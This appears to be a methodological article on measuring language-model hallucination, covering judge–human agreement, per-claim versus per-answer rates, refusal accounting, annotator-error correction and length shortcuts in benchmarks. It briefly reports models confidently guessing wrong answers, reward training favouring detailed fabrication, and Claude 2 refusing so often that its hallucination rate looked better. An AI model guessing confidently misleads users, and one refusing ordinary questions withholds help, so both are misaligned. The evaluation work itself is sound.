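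Part of the gap came from the instructions. The human annotators looked for false claims, but a common type of prompt asks the judge to flag anything the reference answer doesn't support, even if it is true. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask about factual correctness, agreement with people improved for most combinations of judge and answering model. A low kappa can therefore mean that the judge and the people are using different definitions, which is easier to fix than a weak judge.

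In other cases, the judge misses most hallucinations. In the study of mental health chatbots, GPT judges were 54.6% accurate but found only 9.3% of hallucinations. On a second dataset, the same approach found 1.6%.

An average can hide such failures. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models voted on whether chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis met several safety criteria. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The best of the three models had a kappa of 0.75 on its own, so the vote did no better than that model.

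Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking them against people, because several models can make the same mistake and outvote one that labels the text correctly. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against those of Llama 3.1, another language model, but only 0.47 against those of people working alone.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, not all about hallucination. Among those that reported agreement with experts, the median was 0.83 for raw agreement (13 studies) and 0.78 for kappa (10 studies). One study had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. In another, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when it validated concepts the researchers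 had altered. High agreement on one set of items is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on harder ones.

### A procedure for checking labels

These findings suggest the following steps for anyone who labels hallucinations or wants to let a model do it:

1. Write down what counts as a hallucination, including whether unsupported claims count and which source takes precedence. Have everyone label a few practice items, discuss the differences and revise the instructions. Leave these items out of the results.

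2. Label blind. Hide the model's labels and those of other annotators until each person has decided. The researchers behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed people a model's labels only after their first judgement. The model then helped to find cases that people had overlooked, without influencing their original labels.

3. Have two people label a random sample of the same items. The 300 answers that Valjakka and colleagues double-labelled gave a 95% interval for kappa of 0.73 to 0.88, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not to separate two good judges.

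4. Report kappa and the recall for each label, with confidence intervals and the full table of counts. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole answers if the labels are on sentences. Compare the model's kappa with the kappa between people on the same items.

5. Have another person adjudicate the disagreements and record the reason for each. In an audit of 420 items for *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, human and automatic labels differed on 42 items. In 40 of these, the software had failed to extract the model's answer correctly, and only one was a real labelling error. The adjudicator should also check some items on which everyone agreed.

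6. Keep real disagreements. ANAH's sentence about Omar Khayyam's book, for example, could reasonably be contradictory or unverifiable. Forcing a single label would count one reasonable judgement as an error. It is better to store both labels and report the model's score with and without such items.

Checking agreement on rare labels requires a larger sample. If a model finds about 80% of hallucinations, measuring that figure to within five percentage points takes about 250 hallucinated sentences. If only one sentence in ten is hallucinated, people would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen sentences to find that many. They can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the sentences the model flags than of those it passes, then weighting the counts to match the full set. They still need to label a good number of passed sentences, because those include the hallucinations the model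 missed.

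## Turning labels into a hallucination rate for a model

The same labels can give different hallucination rates depending on whether you count sentences or answers. Suppose a model writes ten answers of five sentences each, and five of the 50 sentences are hallucinated. The rate is 10% of sentences. If all five are in one answer, 10% of answers contain a hallucination, but if they are in five different answers, 50% do.

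### Counting statements or answers

HaluEval 2.0, the successor to HaluEval, reports both kinds of rate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, had models answer 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements, then judged them together as true, false or unknown, relying on its own knowledge instead of a reference document. The two rates for *n* answers are:

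micro rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all answers, of (false statements in the answer / all statements in the answer)

macro rate = answers with at least one false statement / *n*

In the example above, the micro rate is 10% either way, while the macro rate is 10% or 50%.

The micro rate gives every answer equal weight, regardless of length. If a model writes one answer consisting of a single false statement and another consisting of nine true ones, its micro rate is 50%, although only 10% of its statements are false. The macro rate rises with answer length. If every statement had an independent 10% chance of being false, 41% of five-statement answers and 88% of twenty-statement answers would contain at least one false statement.

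The choice of rate can reverse a ranking, as these results from HaluEval 2.0 show (in percent):

| Questions | Model | Micro rate | Macro rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Alpaca 7B | 24.42 | 53.52 |
| Biomedicine | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 20.38 | 58.71 |
| General knowledge | text-davinci-002 | 25.93 | 44.51 |
| General knowledge | ChatGPT | 13.21 | 47.19 |

Li and colleagues explain that some models write shorter answers with fewer facts, which leaves fewer chances for an error but also makes the answers less informative. The same problem affects their tests of ways to reduce hallucination, where the result can depend on which rate is used. When they added example answers written by ChatGPT to ChatGPT's own prompt, its macro rate on a set of biomedical questions fell from 48.75% to 38.10%, but its micro rate rose from 14.03% to 18.30%.

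Newer results show similar gaps between rates per claim and per response. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking found that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The newer model's rate was therefore 47% lower per claim but 34% lower per response. Rates for conversations can also be calculated per dialogue. *HalluDial* reports that Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinated in 10.87% of its turns but in 36.96% of whole dialogues.

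The macro rate is the one to use for judging how often an answer needs correcting. The micro rate is usually fairer for comparing models that write at different lengths, but it should appear alongside the average length. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, illustrates why. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, whose answers averaged more than 20 words, had low rates of factual hallucination but tended to have more partly wrong answers than GPT-5, which averaged about eight words.

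HaluEval 2.0 counts only statements that GPT-4 judged false. But Li and colleagues also list unverifiable claims as a type of hallucination, such as a book title they could not find anywhere. If GPT-4 labelled such a title "unknown", the title would not count as a hallucination in either rate.

Like the original, HaluEval 2.0 also favors questions on which ChatGPT's answers differed most, which may inflate the rates and distort comparisons between models. ChatGPT's macro rate in biomedicine rose from 14.66% on the full set to 48.75% on a smaller set that the researchers chose with the same similarity measure, while Llama 2-Chat 7B's rose only from 58.71% to 69.12%. Selecting questions that are hard for ChatGPT could explain its larger increase, though the prompt or the version of ChatGPT may also have changed.

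### What to do with refusals

A refusal is neither a correct answer nor a hallucination, and how we count it can greatly change the result. For example, two models might each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Errors among all questions | 40% | 10% |
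| Errors among attempted questions | 40% | 17% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |
| Correct answers minus errors | 20 | 40 |

Model A does better on accuracy and worse on every other measure. Artificial Analysis calls the fourth measure the hallucination rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, so it is a poor guide to how often users receive wrong answers. Model A scores 100% because it never declines, but a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would also score 100%.

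Error rates can also make a model that declines too often look better than it is. If a model answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99, its error rate is zero on all three definitions. In HaluEval 2.0, Claude 2 had a lower macro rate than ChatGPT on general knowledge, 39.18% against 47.19%, although ChatGPT did better in three of the other four subjects. Li and colleagues attribute Claude 2's lower rate to its refusing so often that few valid answers remained. They don't make clear whether refusals stayed in the denominator. If so, each refusal lowered the rate directly; otherwise, the rate covers only the questions Claude 2 answered, which were probably easier for it.

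It is therefore best to publish the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, so that anyone can calculate every measure in the table. When two models decline different questions, evaluators should also compare them on the questions that both attempted.

Some products complicate this by passing a refused request to another model. When testers tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sometimes fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which it used for roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A score that includes fallback answers is closer to what a user experiences, but it combines the results of two models.

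### Does right-or-wrong grading encourage guessing?

Accuracy favours model A, and most benchmarks report accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, coding and mathematics, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

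If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and refusals earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Declining scores zero, so it is never better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a student who bluffs in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

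"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations originate in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but developers want high scores on benchmarks that penalise that answer.

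Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and an error would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives nine. (The paper gives a penalty of two for 75%, but the formula gives three.)

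The threshold can decide which model wins. Suppose models A and B differ only in that A guesses at the 40 questions B declines, getting ten right and 30 wrong, a success rate of 25%. A scores higher if the threshold is below 25%, and B scores higher if it is above. At 90%, A scores −300 and B scores −40, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0. Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They would state it in the question so that a model can adjust to it, which means one model could be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the test favors whichever model happens to have the right level of caution.

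*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the argument and extends it to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If reward models score long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrication, whatever the benchmarks reward.

The mathematics shows how to maximise a score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing such scores. People don't always follow the incentive to guess. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the writer recalls guessing on multiple-choice questions at school but leaving short-answer questions blank, although a guess might have earned a point. He agrees that models make things up for the same reason students do, and objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes the errors seem incomprehensible. Researchers could test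 the effect of scoring directly by training otherwise identical models with and without an error penalty, then comparing how often they invent answers in ordinary use.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that three categories are too few. A model might say "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date, or ask what the user meant. A long biography with one wrong date is not as bad as one with ten, but both count as errors under their definition. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

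### Correcting for the annotator's mistakes

All these rates assume that the labels are correct. The ANAH annotator that writes out its evidence had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 90% against human labels, so it misses 22% of hallucinated sentences and flags 10% of sound ones. The rate it reports is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

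true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 86% |
| 4% | 12.7% | 75% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 71% |
| 50% | 44.0% | 11% |

Low hallucination rates are hard to compare because most of what the annotator flags is false alarms. A model with a true rate of 4% would appear only slightly worse than one with a rate of 2%, even though it hallucinates twice as often. False alarms distort rates counted per answer even more. If the annotator's mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence answers that contain no hallucination.

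The correction is also very sensitive to the specificity. The 90% estimate comes from 917 sound sentences, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A measured rate of 13.4% corrects to 2.1% at the lower end of that interval and 7.7% at the upper end. When the true rate is near 50%, the same uncertainty has little effect on the corrected rate.

A larger problem arises if the annotator's error rates are different on the new data. For example, two models might both hallucinate in 5% of sentences, but one writes short, plain sentences, on which the annotator's specificity is 95%, and the other writes long ones, on which it is 85%. The measured rates would be 8.7% and 18.2%. Correcting both with a specificity of 90% would give −2% and 12%. A reader would see that the negative rate is wrong but would have no reason to suspect the 12%.

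The safest remedy is to have people check new samples of each model's flagged and passed sentences, so that the estimate doesn't depend on error rates from an older test. If the annotator flags 13.4% of a model's sentences, and people find hallucinations in 29% of the flagged sample and 1.3% of the passed sample, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.134 × 0.29 + 0.866 × 0.013, or about 5%.

HaluEval 2.0 would benefit from such a check. GPT-4's judgements matched human labels 92.6% of the time in biomedicine, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of high reliability. But the 7.4% disagreement is about twice ChatGPT's micro hallucination rate of 3.64% on the full set of biomedical questions, so labelling errors could account for much of that rate or hide a higher one.

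### What ANAH-v2 measured in 2024

Gu and colleagues used their final annotator to measure the hallucination rates of 13 open models. They scored each sentence separately and counted it as hallucinated if it was contradictory or unverifiable. Sentences with no factual claim counted as not hallucinated, so a model could lower its rate by adding polite filler.

Qwen1.5-14B had the lowest hallucination rate with a reference document, at 5.33%, and DeepSeek-67B had the lowest without one, at 47.17%. These models are now old, but their results still show how much a single average can hide. Without a document, Qwen1.5-72B hallucinated less than Qwen1.5-14B (61.62% against 68.82%), but with one it hallucinated much more (15.89% against 5.33%). When Llama 2 13B answered questions about people with a document, it hallucinated in 14.81% of its English sentences and 79.43% of its Chinese ones. Its overall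 rate of 52.17% therefore depends heavily on how much of the test was in Chinese.

Gu and colleagues didn't correct these rates for the annotator's errors. They argue that its bias is consistent and preserves the order of the models. The order would be preserved if the annotator's sensitivity and specificity were the same for every model, but the measured gaps between models would still be too small. An annotator that flags 10% of the sentences that contain no hallucination can't report a rate much below 10% for any model, so if it reported 5.33% for Qwen1.5-14B, its specificity on that model's answers must have been at least 94.7%. Its overall accuracy on its test set was only 89.55%. Its error rates may well have differed between the test set and Qwen1.5-14B's answers.

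### Rates reported in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions without web search. It reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis, the index rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and doesn't penalise refusals. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By about September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

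Artificial Analysis' September results show how much the measures can differ. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67%. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%. Its error rate would then be 24% of all questions, 26% of those it attempted, and about 73% of those it didn't answer correctly, which is how Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher on the index but wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so it must have given fewer wrong answers. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it didn't answer correctly.

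Anthropic's system cards, its reports on model testing, also treat refusals as a separate outcome. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions (those a model must answer from memory) than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown an improvement. Even separate counts miss some problems, because a lucky guess counts as correct. In July of that year, Anthropic had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

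OpenAI's headline figure is harder to interpret. On September 3, 2026, its announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% later that day. By the next day, the original figures were back. Astra's rate was about a third of its predecessor's in the original version and about a fifth in the changed one.

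OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, which is as much as the 4.2% rate itself. According to the announcement, scores are also "the maximum at any effort", so a user who chooses a different amount of reasoning may get a different rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of items. With 200 items, the 95% margin of error on 4.2% would be nearly three points, and a drop to 2% could be due to chance. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about half a point, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

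Vectara's ranking instead measures the share of summaries that stray from a document given to the model. CodingFleet lists a rate of 8.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, and notes that a model's score can vary with the company hosting it. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 5.8% with one host and 6.3% with another, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.1% and 4.9%. Hosts may compress a model to save computing power or add their own instructions, and either could affect its summaries. But on a test of 1,000 summaries, chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size, so it is worth repeating the comparison before choosing a host.

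## Checking whether a score can be earned without checking facts

A detector can score well on a benchmark without checking any facts if the hallucinated answers look different from the correct ones. Length is the easiest difference to test for, and in some benchmarks it is enough to predict most of the labels.

### Answer length in HaluEval

A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated is right on 93.3% of HaluEval's question-answering items. The rule uses neither the question nor the background text. ChatGPT scored 62.6% on the same items in 2023, and the ANAH-v2 annotator scored 81.54% on HaluEval in 2024. The best length rules for dialogue and summaries are 67–83% accurate, which is still well above guessing.

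The false answers tend to be longer because Li and colleagues allowed them about five extra words. The right answers are mostly names and other short phrases. Five English words with their spaces take up nearly 30 characters, so a false answer that uses the full allowance will exceed 27 characters even if the right answer is a single word. Right answers are typically under 25 characters long, while false ones are most often around 50.

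The examples in the HaluEval paper make the benchmark look much harder to game than it is. In one, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70", with 15 characters each. In another, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party", with 12 each, so the length rule would miss both errors.

Other features of the wording matter too. A baseline in *PARALLAX* (2026) that uses only the text of an answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal answers and 0.71 on a medical benchmark. This is a problem for detectors that read a model's internal activity, which researchers hope will reveal whether the model represents a statement as false. If such a detector does no better than the text-only baseline, differences in wording are enough to explain its score.

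A detector trained on HaluEval can learn these differences. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks in turn. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, the researchers' own benchmark. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain errors that models made without being told to. Hallucinations are also less common in these two benchmarks, which lowers F1, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. On TRIVIA+, the detector was 72.7% accurate, while labeling every answer as free of hallucinations would be about 65% accurate.

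Newer benchmarks can have the same flaw. PHANTOM provides a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each of its questions about US company filings. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, analysed 15,443 of these pairs and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, but at least half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the hallucinations and pass at least half of the faithful answers, for an accuracy of at least 75%. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote both kinds of answer, so the gap doesn't come from a difference between models.

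### Labels that depend on length

Answer length can also distort the labels. Many researchers label answers with ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference answer, and count any answer below a cut-off as hallucinated. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers, "The capital of France is Paris." Only one of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. This correct answer would fall below the common cut-off of 0.3 and count as a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

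*The Illusion of Progress* tested how often this happens. Three people judged 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real search questions, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Agreement with people was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The paper's text credits ROUGE with high precision, but its table gives a precision of 40.1% and a recall of 95.7%. The counts below are not in the paper, but they reproduce every figure in that table if "agreement" means kappa:

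| Labelled by | Wrong answers flagged, of 70 | Correct answers flagged, of 130 | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.723 |

ROUGE caught as many wrong answers as the judge did, but it also flagged most of the correct ones as wrong. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary sample.

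They then replaced ROUGE's labels with the judge's and recalculated the AUROC of several detectors. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own words, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. Eigenscore and eRank analyse the model's internal representations. These are the results for Mistral on the search questions:

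| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE's labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, the largest of all, but calculates it relative to the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, however, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher with the judge's labels.

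Some of these detectors mostly track answer length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Even with the judge's labels, averaging the length of repeated answers to a question gave a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The researchers also repeated sentences within the answers, which added no facts. With ROUGE's labels, this raised AUROC on the search questions from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

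Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove when labelling errors distort a comparison between detectors. Let *A* be a detector's true AUROC, *a* the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to:

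measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have one of 0.74, and a detector with 0.70 will appear to have 0.66. Both scores' distances from 0.5 shrink by the same factor, so the better detector still scores higher.

This no longer holds if the labels and the detector share a bias. Suppose the labels mark only the long answers as wrong, and a detector ranks answers only by length. If length had nothing to do with truth, the detector's real AUROC would be 0.5, but its measured AUROC would be 1. A detector that checked facts would get a lower measured score.

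Other shared features could cause the same bias. Santilli and colleagues give the example of rare words, which might make a detector less confident and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

People also rated 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83–0.86 between people and 0.80–0.85 between people and an LLM judge, but only about 0.2 for ROUGE with a cut-off of 0.3, and zero with a cut-off of 0.5. Because these answers were chosen at random, ROUGE's poor result in *The Illusion of Progress* can't be due only to the choice of disputed answers.

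The two studies' results differ on how useful length is when an LLM judge provides the labels. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, the length baselines came last, possibly because asking for a single brief but complete sentence left little variation in length. Anyone testing a detector would do better to measure the length baseline on their own data than to rely on either result.

### When length is a real signal

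Longer answers have more chances to include a false claim, so a detector that uses length isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked three kinds of question about each. They counted an output as hallucinated if it invented a finding or missed one. Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for the others, and length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782.

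Part of the link between length and hallucination comes from mixing different types of questions. When asked for a diagnosis, GPT-5.1 wrote 2,752 characters on average and hallucinated in 96.5% of its outputs. On yes-or-no questions, it averaged 339 characters and hallucinated in 29.8%. An output's length therefore helps to identify which type of question the model was answering.

Within each kind of question, answer length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses and 0.645 for open descriptions, but it was useless for yes-or-no questions (0.449). Even the 0.789 may partly reflect which model wrote the answer, because one of the six, BiomedCLIP, averaged only 128 characters on diagnoses and hallucinated less often than the other five.

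Wang and Li suggest using length to decide which outputs a person should review. That is reasonable if the relationship holds for those outputs. But a doctor can't use length to identify which finding is wrong, and a short false report would go unreviewed.

Length-matched subsets can show whether a detector uses anything besides answer length. For example, a test might have 500 short answers, of which 100 are hallucinated, and 500 long ones, of which 400 are hallucinated. Flagging every long answer would be 80% accurate. A matched subset could keep all 100 short hallucinated answers and all 100 long sound ones, plus 100 short sound answers and 100 long hallucinated ones picked at random. The length rule would be only 50% accurate on these 400 answers, so a detector that still does well must be using something other than length.

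*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) applied this kind of matching to answers from four models on two datasets. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500–0.530. However, matching discards data and overrepresents unusual items, such as short hallucinations, so the matched result is best reported alongside the result for the full set.

Another option is to keep all the answers and report results separately for each length group. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the proposed detector beat an LLM judge in all four length groups, with an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each. It also had the higher score on the longest tenth of answers, 0.865 against 0.803, but there were only 31 of these answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

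These groups still contain some variation in length, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. The method also fails if nearly all the answers are the same length. On one dataset, 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's responses reached the 256-token limit.

A third method is to calculate how strongly a detector's score correlates with length after accounting for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a detector based on a model's confidence in the first word of its answer. For Llama on one set of questions, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so correctness explained nearly all of it. On another set it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, which suggests the detector was partly responding to length itself.

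### When the labels are wrong

An example in the HaluEval paper shows how uncertain a label can be. ChatGPT listed "July 4, 1776 - Declaration of Independence signing" among important dates in US history. Li and colleagues call this a hallucination because most of the signing took place on 2 August, according to Wikipedia. But Congress adopted the Declaration on 4 July, and many people loosely call that event the "signing", so the label is too strict unless the phrase refers to the signatures themselves.

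They also treat ChatGPT's growth figures for China and India as incorrect. Its figure for China in 2019, 6.1%, differs from the World Bank figure they cite by 0.1 percentage points. Statistical agencies often revise such figures, and annotators and detectors can't label them consistently without a rule for how large a difference counts as an error.

Wrong labels can change which model appears best. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine models using a benchmark's original labels and then corrected ones. The ranking changed, and scores were generally higher with the corrected labels.

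Finding such errors doesn't require rechecking every item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' right and wrong answers. An item that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right, for example, may well have the wrong label. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

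On the mislabelled items, one reward model agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that reproduces the mistakes in an answer key may have trained on it. The benchmarks tested were multiple-choice and preference benchmarks, but the same check would work on a hallucination benchmark.

TRIVIA+ shows how different kinds of labelling error affect a detector's score. It has 3,224 answers to questions about documents of up to 94,000 characters. Even after training, individual annotators were only about 77% accurate, so Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence. They then swapped these labels for less reliable ones and measured how accurate several detectors appeared to be. One detector was an LLM judge with three labelled examples in its prompt:

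| Labels used to score the detector | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| The final human labels | 73.8% |
| 15% reversed at random | 65.6% |
| 15% replaced with labels from annotators who disagreed with the final label | 68.4–71.6% |
| Labels from an LLM judge | 93.0% |

Random label errors lowered the detector's apparent accuracy by about the expected amount. If 15% of labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the detector, its apparent accuracy should fall from 73.8% to 66.7% (0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15).

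The judge's labels were only 74.9% accurate, yet they raised the detector's apparent accuracy by 19 points. The detector was nearly the same judge, so many of its mistakes matched the labels and counted as correct. Santilli and colleagues describe this kind of shared bias. Researchers who use an LLM judge to label a test should avoid testing a similar judge on it.

Noise in the training labels did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, with little difference between random and systematic errors. A judge given labelled examples in its prompt was even less sensitive to noise, because there were only three examples.

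### Other shortcuts

Some tests have answers that can be guessed from the options alone, without seeing the question. TruthfulQA is a popular benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. In its original multiple-choice version, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the four options are "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. On a sample of 256 questions, always picking the option least like the others was 73% accurate, compared with 60% for GPT-4 at its release. TruthfulQA now also has a version with two options per question.

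ANAH has a possible shortcut too, because InternLM-7B hallucinated in 57.0% of its English sentences and GPT-3.5 in only 8.8%. If each model wrote half the sentences, a detector that told the two apart by writing style alone, without reading the reference document, would catch 87% of hallucinations and correctly pass 68% of sound sentences. Nobody seems to have tested whether ANAH's annotators do this. Reporting their accuracy separately for each model's answers would be an easy way to check.

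The model that wrote the answer can also use a shortcut. A model that doesn't know where someone was born might guess Russia because the surname ends in "-kov". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this by inventing 20,000 people with birthplaces, employers and other details. They varied how strongly surnames predicted these details and trained small models on some of the profiles. Detectors found it harder to recognise the models' false answers about people left out of the training data when the link was stronger.

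The detectors relied on the models' confidence or internal activity, and a model can be as confident in a guess based on a surname as in a fact it has learned. Training the models to say "I don't know" also worked less well when the link between surname and answer was strong. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, were no better.

The researchers found a similar pattern in existing models answering real questions. They measured how often the subjects of each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how strongly a model would associate them. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave more consistent answers when the association was strong. The researchers tested a full set of detectors on two open models, and most detectors did barely better than guessing on the questions and answers with the strongest association.

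These results mean that a confidence-based detector can score well on a test with few misleading associations and then fail on questions where the obvious guess is wrong. Wang and colleagues also argue from a simplified mathematical model that this is hard to avoid, because a model that generalises well has to learn such associations. A model that only memorised its training data would be easy to check but useless for anything new. The results don't apply directly to Q² or ANAH's annotators, which compare an answer with a document.

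### How to audit a benchmark

The first check is a length-only baseline. The evaluator chooses the best length cut-off on half of the items, tests it on the other half, and publishes the result next to the detector's score. All the answers to a question stay in the same half. If several models wrote the answers, the evaluator does the same with a baseline that uses only the name of the model that wrote each answer.

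The next check is to train a simple classifier on the answers alone, without the question or the document. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A large language model is less suitable for this test because it might recognise a false answer from memory, which would be using knowledge rather than a shortcut. *PARALLAX* treats an internal-state detector as suspect unless it beats the text-only baseline by more than 0.05.

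Another useful check is to change the evidence but keep the answer the same. If the document says "U.S. Highway 60", a detector should reject the answer "U.S. Highway 70". If the document is then edited to say 70 throughout, the detector should accept that answer. A detector that relies on the answer's length or style will give the same verdict both times. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a related test for detectors that are supposed to judge a model's reasoning. Deleting the steps that state the final answer, while leaving the reasoning intact, considerably changed many detectors' results.

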